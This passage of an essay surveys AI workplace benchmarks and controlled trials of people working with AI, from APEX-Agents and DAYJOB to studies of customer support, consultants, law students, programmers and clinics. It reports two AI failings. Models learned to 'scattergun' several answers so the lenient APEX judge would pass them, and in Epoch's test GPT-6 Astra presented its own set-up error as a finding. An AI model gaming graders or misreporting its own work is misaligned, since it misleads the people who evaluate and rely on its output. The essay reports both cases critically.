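Files that a model can reopen avoid the size limit. Patel objects that summaries lose the reasons behind decisions. He had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo an improvement after it compressed the session into a summary that didn't explain why the improvement was there. That is a good argument against summaries but a weaker one against complete records, which an agent can search. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures whether systems improve with experience over sequences of related tasks, 301 tasks in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained as much from plain in-context learning, where the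 experience stays in the window, as it did inside Claude Code, which cost about a quarter more. Sonnet improved in both setups, so some learning from experience already happens without any change to the model. The newer and stronger Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below Sonnet, which suggests that this ability doesn't simply rise with general skill.

The remaining remedy is further training on the job itself. Patel doubts this would work, because his editors never needed a training exercise built for each part of their work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies below the essay that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that a training process could do the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples for each lesson, but he sees these as differences of degree. He thinks a little extra training would probably fix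 the models' problems with the podcast tasks, and that nobody has yet turned such training into an easy-to-use product.

New training can also overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method for retaining knowledge.

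Other critics blame the user. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, thinks the limits exist only for people who don't fully use the tools, and that a hundred hours is too little. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less sceptical than Patel, and reports that once he works out how to make AI do a task, it can keep doing it. Both may be right about their own experience, but in their accounts the person does the learning and the set-up. If a hundred hours isn't enough, the set-up takes a long time, and a single podcast may never save enough time to make up for it.

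Greenblatt argued that something other than learning on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks, and events since June 2025 have favoured his view. Better general skill has been enough to raise the best scores on the Remote Labor Index steeply, although every project there is a single job for a new client. Patel's argument is stronger for work that serves the same people for years, which none of the comparisons with professionals has tested.

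In December 2025 Patel predicted that AI companies would release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. A co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario had given even odds of reaching that level by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research itself.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel also supports his view by noting that developers pay to train models in advance to use web browsers and Excel, which he argues would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. This doesn't quite follow, because teaching Excel once and selling the result to millions of customers may be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. One client's habits are different, since they are worth learning only for the people who work with that client. A developer has no reason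 to teach them in advance, so a model would have to learn them on the job.

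## Benchmarks that imitate a real workplace

Several benchmarks now put agents in roughly the position of a new employee, who knows none of a client's habits but can open the shared folder, read old emails and work out what an assignment needs. The request is short, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in files that also contain many irrelevant ones. GDPval supplied the right files with each request, so it didn't test this part of the work.

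Some of these tests also contain traps. AutomationBench has 600 office workflows across 47 simulated applications, with misleading records planted in the data, according to the overview in *ShellBench* (2026). Workspace-Bench includes several old versions of the same file.

### APEX-Agents: the files a project leaves behind

To build APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had teams of professionals carry out 33 invented projects, each lasting five to ten days. In one, consultants help a company called PureLife Wellness plan its expansion abroad. The team members took roles such as partner and associate, and one played the customer. They sent emails, did research, and produced spreadsheets and slides. The files they left behind, 166 per project on average, became the agent's workplace. The agent can use mail, chat, a calendar and office programs, but not the web.

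The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 each for investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio (share price divided by earnings per share), taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts. The answer is a single number, but it is wrong if the agent opens the wrong version of either file.

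An AI judge checks each answer against a rubric with about four items on average, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. The judge agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts. Professionals who hadn't written the tasks attempted 96 of them, taking an average of 1.37 hours each. Vidgen and colleagues used these attempts to check that the tasks were fair but don't report a pass rate for them, so the benchmark has no expert baseline.

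In January 2026, the best model passed 24.0% of the tasks, and every model scored zero on at least 40% of its attempts. The models were also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of tasks on a single attempt, 40.0% at least once in eight attempts, and 11.0% on all eight.

The task writers had tested their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and made them harder in response. Those three models scored between 18.3% and 18.4%. The two models that did better, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, weren't used in this testing. This may be the selection effect Mercor warned about, in which a benchmark is hardest for the models used to develop it.

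### How much of the rise to 75.5% is real

The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. By late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had scored 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. However, Mercor replaced the benchmark with a new version between those dates.

Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain the reasons in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. Models had learned to give several answers where the files pointed to one, a habit Mercor calls scattergunning. The old judge checked only whether the right answer appeared, so these replies usually passed. A banker who can't decide between the mean and the median doesn't normally submit a valuation for each, because the client would then have to choose. The new judge gives zero to replies that scattergun. Some older models lost more than 20 points this way, even though their instructions warned them about this. Most of the newest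 models lost nothing.

Mercor also cut the benchmark to 80 tasks per field and removed ambiguities. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the 30% and 75.5% scores are not comparable.

Figures from just before the change suggest how large it was. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* then listed the average share of rubric items that models met. Claude Fable 5.1 met 55.7% in banking and 65.4% in consulting. In law it was outside the top three, so it met at most 66.5%, which puts its overall average at no more than 62.5%. Because a pass requires meeting every item, the share of tasks it passed can't have been higher than that average. On the new version, it passed 68.6% of the tasks.

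The new version therefore added at least six points to Fable 5.1's score. It probably added more, because in January the best model's pass rate was about 15 points below its average share of items. If that gap was the same in September, Fable 5.1 would have passed about 47% of the old tasks, which would mean the new version added about 20 points.

Much of the rise is still real. On the old tasks, the best average share of items met rose from 39.5% in January to about 60% in September. Scores on the new version, which are comparable with one another, have also kept rising. Google's Gemini 4 Argon later reached 82.4%, with a margin of error of about four points, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. Tools and reasoning effort affect scores even on identical tasks, so the scores in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), for example, can't be compared directly with those on Mercor's leaderboard,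 where models run at maximum effort.

### Agents that don't open the mail

When Mercor removed the ambiguities, it mostly put the missing details where an employee would look for them, such as in an email about how the firm does its calculations. The instructions tell the agent that such information is in the files, but agents differ widely in how often they look for it. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in about 15%.

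On the same tasks, Kimi K3's pass rate was 29.7 percentage points higher when it searched than when it didn't, and Fable 5.1's was 24.3 points higher. If searching caused the whole difference, Kimi K3 could gain about 25 points by always searching (85% of 29.7). The true gain is probably smaller, since an agent that searches may also be working more carefully in other ways.

These tests cover only part of the job. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said 47% of their time goes to core activities such as research, modelling and drafting, and 28% to meetings and other communication. APEX-Agents imitates the core activities. The files contain every fact the agent needs, and its instructions forbid it to ask for clarification. A good score therefore shows that the agent can find written context in a crowded folder, but not that it can learn facts a client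 mentions only in conversation.

### Finished projects and whole working days

The professionals behind APEX-Agents invented their projects, but *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, is based on projects that experts had completed. More than 250 experts helped turn them into over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, and a program can check the result of each task. Dawn Song, who announced the benchmark, stressed in posts reprinted in *AI #172* that it uses no human judges.

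At launch, the average pass rate in the benchmark's hardest tier was below 1% across many combinations of models and scaffolds. The best combination may have done better. On the whole benchmark, every model scored below 25% in July 2026, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026).

*Agents' Last Exam* attributes the gap between high benchmark scores and small economic effects largely to benchmarks that rarely measure sustained work on valuable projects. This is plausible, but its own benchmark requires a program to check every result, which excludes work that is hard to score, such as advertising.

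ORGWorld tests whether an agent can keep working through a simulated nine-hour day, which short tasks can't show. The agent must follow the organisation's rules and handle changing duties without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The gap between models is much wider than on APEX-Agents. One explanation is that breaking a single rule early can spoil the rest of the day.

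### The deadline Anna didn't ask about

Clients often don't know which question to ask, and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests whether agents notice when this happens in tax work. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, worked with tax experts to build 50 assignments with 1,789 files. The median assignment has 30 files and the largest has 123. The files include tax returns, contracts, payroll records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. In one assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but the log of its crews' jobs shows work in five states, and it may owe tax in each.

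In another, a woman called Anna plans to sell her condo. She moved out in August 2024 and wants to know whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax purposes. US home sellers can usually exclude up to $250,000 of their gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent checked both dates and correctly concluded that Anna qualifies on either.

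But Anna stops qualifying at about the end of August 2027. The five-year period then reaches back to August 2022 and contains exactly two years in which she lived there. A month later it contains only 23 months. If she paid 15% tax on the gain, missing the deadline could cost her as much as $37,500. This matters even if she plans to sell in January, because a buyer may drop out, and the deadline limits how long she can wait for a better offer.

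Claude Opus 5.5 found the deadline in all five of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra found it in none of its five. If every attempt had an even chance of finding it, a split this clean would occur about once in 500 times. The difference therefore almost certainly comes from how the two models handle such a request. The result also shows that current models can find things a client has overlooked.

Opus 5.5 failed in a different way when a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts. It told them they weren't legally married and advised them to keep the accounts separate. Surge AI presents this as a plan built on an unverified assumption. The model needed to check that assumption before relying on it, whereas Anna's adviser needed to add a fact she hadn't asked for.

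An attempt at a DAYJOB assignment passes if it meets at least 95% of the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time, Fable 5.1 9.6% and Opus 5.5 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at each of the 50 assignments, those rates would equal 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, and these differences are too small to rank the models.

As on CL-bench, an attempt passes only if it meets every item on the rubric, so the scores understate the quality of the work. On a rubric with 20 items, an agent that met each item 82% of the time, independently, would pass only about 2% of its attempts. People might not do much better, judging by the accountants in Mercor's study. DAYJOB's areas include small businesses and estates, the two that the family firm's tax plan needs. On this evidence, an agent would get most of the plan right, but an adviser would still have to check all of it.

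### GDPx and the price of frontier models

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel, 2026), a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and AI, tests models in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and quantitative trading. It leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel chose the fields this way because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can earn a high return on the most capable models. Most broad benchmarks try to represent the economy, as GDPval does by selecting large sectors, and they consider this a mistake for tracking frontier models. Fourteen specialist companies helped write the 206 tasks in GDPx.

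When SemiAnalysis launched *GDPx* in early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. By 26 November, the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

Some models' scores are lower because their safety classifiers, programs that block requests on dangerous subjects, sometimes stop them from attempting the tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. The benchmark also lowers scores in law and finance by giving no credit for partly correct work, and at launch nearly every model scored exactly zero in those two fields. Kan and colleagues later published a second ranking that gives partial credit in law and finance and leaves out the three fields affected by classifiers. SemiAnalysis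 wanted tasks that the best models would mostly fail, so a score of 19.3% isn't an estimate of how much of a lawyer's or chip designer's ordinary work AI can do.

Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, and that the gap will widen as better and more expensive models arrive. On *Agents' Last Exam*, according to Song, Fable 5 cost about $15.70 per task, GPT-5.5 about $3.80 and Composer 2.5 about $1.33, and the three performed about equally well. If a person can do a task for $10, Fable 5 would be too expensive even before counting the cost of review. For an expert task that costs $1,200 by hand, the choice of model hardly affects the total cost, and a model that fails less often is worth far more than the extra $14.

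So the argument is sound as a forecast of who will buy the newest models, but ordinary tasks can still be automated, since a firm can give those to a cheaper model. If prices for a given level of performance keep falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found, work that costs $15.70 today will cost about $1.20 a year from now. GDPx also doesn't show that frontier models already pay off in expert fields. It measures whether they complete difficult tasks, and they fail at more than 80% of them. They could still pay off by completing easier expert tasks or producing useful drafts, which GDPx wasn't designed to measure.

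### A researcher tries to automate his own job

Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho doubts that any benchmark of this kind can predict automation. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), he argues that developers want tests they can run quickly and often, which limits the tests to clean tasks with closed answers. He proposes giving up some rigour and having people try AI on tasks they really do. In February 2026 he tried to get AI to do three of his own tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and it failed at all three.

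Claude Code rebuilt a web page where visitors can experiment with an economic model that has more than forty settings. The page worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data Ho gave it. He sent it about forty comments over two rounds, as his colleagues would on a draft, but still preferred to start from scratch. He also asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website, a task that takes him about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes.

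| Ho's task | His estimate of success by the end of 2026 | When he expected an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the web page | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Writing the article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publishing the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Of the three tasks, publishing the article is the closest to routine, because Ho could write down nearly every step, yet he expected AI to master it later than the programming. At the time, agents were much worse at clicking through websites than at writing code. They have since improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

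Ho also expects his job to outlast these three tasks. Even if AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast than its staff do, the staff would still have to understand the answers and think of follow-up questions during the recording. This is the O-ring argument from the worker's point of view, and Ho thinks the bottleneck can move surprisingly far before AI replaces the whole job.

### Why 65% still means rejected work

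Epoch AI extended Ho's experiment into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Stewart, each model got about as much context as a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and attempted each task once without human help.

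In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch scored the models' work against the rubric it would use for an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The three write that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because rubric items differ in difficulty and models may collect most of their points on the easy ones. Models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Someone also has to check all of the work to find the 35% that is wrong, and one wrong item can invalidate others that looked right.

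GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, a small trial run before the full version, is an example of this. Astra was testing other AI models and set their token budget, the maximum amount of text a model may write, too low. In 22% of the runs, the model under test returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher who saw that many blanks would first suspect the set-up. The calculations based on those runs may have been correct, but the conclusion was invalid, and a reader who saw only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt it.

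Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart too cluttered to make any point clearly, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean and simple one. Deciding what to leave out depends on knowing what the reader should take away, and the model didn't infer this from the examples. The examples were finished charts, so they didn't show what the designers had removed.

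In general, models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on open-ended ones. A clearly defined task can still be niche. Models were better at expert tasks like analysing the data for a new report, which never recur in quite the same form, than at choosing what to put in a chart.

Fable 5.1 did reach Epoch's standard on one task, making a basic chart, which it could do acceptably on the first try most of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. It was probably the most common task on the list and was the first to be removed, as the narrow claim predicts. Removing it also lowered the leaders' average, which would have been about 68% if the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task with a score of 100%. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will keep showing that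 AI can't do the job, so the number of dropped tasks is as informative as the score.

The comparison with employees is somewhat unfair to the models. They got the context a new employee would get but were held to Epoch's standard for finished work, and a new employee's first draft would often come back with comments too. Ho's forty comments weren't enough to fix Claude Opus 4.5's article, but that was an older model, and the October test allowed no comments.

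In a report dated 17 November, Hong repeated the test with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of them met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This is consistent with Fable 5.2's steep rise on the Remote Labor Index, where the work has to satisfy only one client's brief. Epoch's test requires the work to meet every requirement of Epoch's editors, designers and researchers, including many that they learned by working there.

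### Knowledge, context and seeing what matters

An agent can fail because it doesn't know a rule or technique, because it lacks a fact about the case, or because it has both and doesn't see what follows from them. Ignorance of the field causes only a minority of the failures in these tests.

| Case | Did the agent know the subject? | Could it reach the facts? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
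| APEX-Agents, Kimi K3 | Usually | Yes, in the emails | It seldom searched them |
| Anna's condo, GPT-6 Astra | Yes, it applied the two-year rule | Yes, it had the dates | It considered only the dates she mentioned |
| Pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra | Probably | Yes, it could see the blank answers | It treated its own mistake as a result |
| Chart, Fable 5.1 | Yes | Partly, from examples | It put in too much |

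The table shows cases that the benchmark makers chose to describe, and they had reason to pick striking lapses of judgement over gaps in knowledge. Missing knowledge may explain more of the failures on GDPx, where nearly every model scored zero in law and finance.

Missing context is the easiest of these problems to fix when the context is written down. Someone can tell the agent which folder to open, or the developer can train the agent to look for the context itself. The rise in APEX-Agents scores suggests that developers are doing this training. An agent that searches well reads only a few of the 166 files, so the limits of long inputs matter less here.

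An agent's failure to see what matters is harder for the user to fix. Anna's adviser could ask the agent to report any deadline that would change the advice, and Astra would probably then find it. But someone has to know that deadlines matter in this case, just as someone in the pilot experiment would have had to know to tell the agent to check the token budget. The person who can write these instructions has already done the part of the work that takes judgement. In terms of the break-even formula, the briefing gets longer and the reviewer has to look for omissions.

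Running a second model is a cheaper remedy, since an attempt costs little compared with an hour of a tax adviser's time. Opus 5.5 would have caught the deadline that Astra missed. But a second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. For the couple with the retirement accounts, it would have had to check whether they were married.

None of these remedies covers the family firm's quarrel, which probably left no written trace. In these benchmarks, an attentive agent can work out the answer from emails, logs and receipts because the task writers put the necessary information there.

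## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

The family firm's tax adviser could be given an agent to work with rather than compete against, and her employer could see whether she writes better plans, or the same plans in less time. Benchmarks don't show this, because they test the model alone and leave out the time a person spends briefing it, reading its work and correcting it. In a controlled experiment, researchers let some people use AI, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups produce, so time spent on briefing and review lowers the measured gain.

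Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without access to AI, because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, the weakest fifth of one group of customer service workers used AI suggestions in 39.3% of their chats, and the strongest fifth in 18.3%. A simple comparison of chats with and without AI would probably have made the tool look harmful, although the tool raised customers' ratings on average.

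Experiments also show who gains most from AI: experienced people, as the narrow claim predicts, or novices, as the wide claim does.

### Customer support: copying the best workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies 5,172 workers who give technical support by chat for a large US software company. Most are in the Philippines and answer small business owners' questions about payroll, taxes and accounts. An average chat takes about 40 minutes, mostly spent diagnosing the problem. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies workers could send, edit or ignore. Its makers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers.

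Workers resolved 15% more problems an hour with the tool. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not change significantly and resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats. Workers with the tool did as well after two months in the job as others did after more than six months.

The tool seems to have passed on the best workers' habits, such as asking more questions before proposing a solution. After weaker workers got it, their messages became more like those of stronger workers. When the system was down, workers who had used it for a few months and usually followed its advice still finished chats faster than before they had it. Outages were rare, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that people had learned from using it.

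The study also compared common problems with rare ones. The two most common topics made up half of all chats, and the tool cut the time spent on them by about 10%. It cut the time by 14% on moderately rare topics and 11% on the rarest, but made no suggestions on topics with too little training data. After controlling for a topic's overall frequency, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a reduction of 15% on the topics a worker had seen least and 10% on those the worker had seen most. The tool therefore helped most when the company had plenty of examples and the individual worker had few. A task that is rare for one worker may be common in a model's training data, as with rare diseases.

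Managers decided who got the tool and when, so most of this study wasn't a randomised experiment. The researchers compared workers before and after they got the tool, using those still waiting for it as a comparison group. Only a pilot with about 50 workers used random assignment, and the researchers had no data on its control group.

### The best workers at Alibaba got worse

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger trial at Alibaba, which did use random assignment. It covered 5,940 customer service workers with less than a year in the job, who dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them had a tool that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access to the tool cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and raised ratings by 0.042 points out of five. Those averages include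 the many chats in which workers ignored the suggestions. The estimated effect of using the tool was about four times as large.

Customers got quicker and more pleasant service, but the tool didn't solve more of their problems. The share who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change, which makes sense because the tool couldn't approve a refund that Alibaba's rules didn't allow.

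The table shows the effect of access on workers grouped by their ratings before the trial.

| Workers' earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Length of the chat | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | No clear change | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
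| Highest fifth | −3.9% | No clear change | −0.28 |

The best workers' customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted a rhythm that already worked well. These workers handle two or three chats at once. When the best ones used the tool, they replied about 9% more slowly and stayed away from each chat about 27% longer, though the evidence for the longer absences is weak. Even the best workers in the trial were newcomers, so it can't show how the tool affects veterans.

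*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 trial at Alibaba in which some workers answered only the chats that were unsuitable for an AI agent and supervised the agent as it handled the rest. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended, about six months after giving them all the suggestion tool.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

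The customer support tool helped with work its makers had trained it to do. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't know whether a model can do a task. They ran their experiment in 2023 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, using OpenAI's GPT-4. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

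On 18 tasks that involved inventing and marketing a product, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders rated their work about 32% higher, according to Harvard's D3 in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier exercise improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%.

The researchers also deliberately set a brand strategy case that GPT-4 would get wrong. The consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial hint in the notes.

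| Group | Correct answers on the brand strategy case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompts | 60.0% |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary of AI ability the jagged frontier. AI can do well on one task and badly on another that seems equally hard to a consultant, and nothing in its fluent answers shows which kind of task it has been given.

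The result shows that review can fail even when professionals are working in their own field. It doesn't measure how often such tasks come up, because the researchers picked the case to defeat the model. The two AI groups averaged 19 points below the group without AI, so almost a quarter of the people who would have found the right answer alone ended up with a wrong one. The break-even calculation for a one-off expert task assumed that the reviewer catches every failure, but many reviewers here didn't. The short introduction to prompts didn't help, perhaps because it made people trust the model more.

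### Law students

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the results blind. Students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and not on every task. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained most.

A year later, Schwarcz and other colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They recruited 127 students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. For each of six tasks, a student used no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers. Both tools clearly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks,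 by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. o1-preview did especially well on complex tasks.

Higher output with AI could hide a loss of skill. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this in 2026 with about 100 second- and third-year law students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The students drew together legal materials, applied the rules and revised their analysis, and some lost access to AI partway through. AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Students who had used AI early also did better later without it, which surprised the researchers, Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* He attributes this to AI having helped them understand the legal framework. He was more worried about students using AI to revise their work.

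Across the three trials, the gains in quality grew as the models improved, although the tasks and students also changed. All the participants were still in training, so the results can't show how AI affects the work of a partner with twenty years of practice. The blind comparisons of answers by AI and law professors don't show that either, because no professor used AI.

### Programmers in code they knew well

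The best-known experiment on experienced people had the opposite result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

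The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had saved them 20%. With only 16 people, the margin of error is wide, from 2% to 39% longer.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons, including the projects' size and high standards of quality. The result also fits the break-even formula. Someone who has worked on a program for five years can often see at once what to change, and knows why earlier changes were made. Explaining that to a model takes time, and so does checking code written without that knowledge. A tax adviser who has known a family for years is in a similar position.

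In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It brought back ten of the original programmers and added 47 others, who completed more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Same programmers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
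| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimated effect for the original group is similar in size to the earlier one but in the opposite direction. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, nevertheless describes the estimate as essentially unchanged.

METR calls the new figures very weak evidence because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

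Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take ten hours each by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't speed up the others, so it saves 40 of the 100 hours. If the programmer submits only the other five, the experiment shows no saving. METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, finds speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and programmers.

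Asking people directly would avoid this problem, but they misjudge their own speed. Respondents to METR's May 2026 survey reported a median threefold gain in speed. They also said that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the 16 programmers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. METR's own staff, who know that the programmers misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey.

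Even a correct measure of time per task leaves out what happens to the code afterwards. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers, which by May 2026 showed lasting gains for individuals. Bugs, incidents and time spent reviewing code had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data don't come from an experiment, so AI may not be the only cause, but they suggest that some of the burden moves to the colleagues who check the work.

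### Clinics in Kenya

Medical trials can measure whether the people the work serves end up better off. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see patients on their own after three years of study and a year of supervised practice. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes as they are typed. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light for advice, and a red light for a safety risk, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

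*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. With AI, one fewer visit in every 18 had a diagnostic error, which implies that about a third of the visits without AI had one. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, a further sign that AI judges tend to favor AI. Officers also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits that began with a red light fell from 45% to 35%.

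Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda and OpenAI, call this a quality improvement study with "cluster-assigned" groups rather than a randomised trial. A randomised trial of the tool followed in Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that trial, which covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Of the officers, 52 were randomly assigned to have the AI, and the others used the same record system without it.

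Reviewers who didn't know which group a visit came from judged the AI group's notes more complete and its diagnoses and treatment plans better, according to the medical reference service epocrates. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, not a significant difference. The earlier study also found no significant difference in how patients felt.

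The tests comparing AI with physicians scored treatment plans by whether experts approved of them. In a trial in Kenya, experts approved of the plans, but the patients did no better, at least within two weeks. This may be partly because few patients had room to improve. With about 4,800 patients in each group and so few failures, the trial could have missed a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.6%.

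Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She credits the tool with helping her notice it, and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the referral, the infant might still have seemed well after 14 days, in which case the trial would have counted the visit as a success.

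### Radiologists reading mammograms

A Swedish trial followed patients for much longer. It included about 106,000 women who had mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Normally two radiologists read every scan. For half of the women, software sorted the scans first, so that one radiologist read some and two read others (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

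| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
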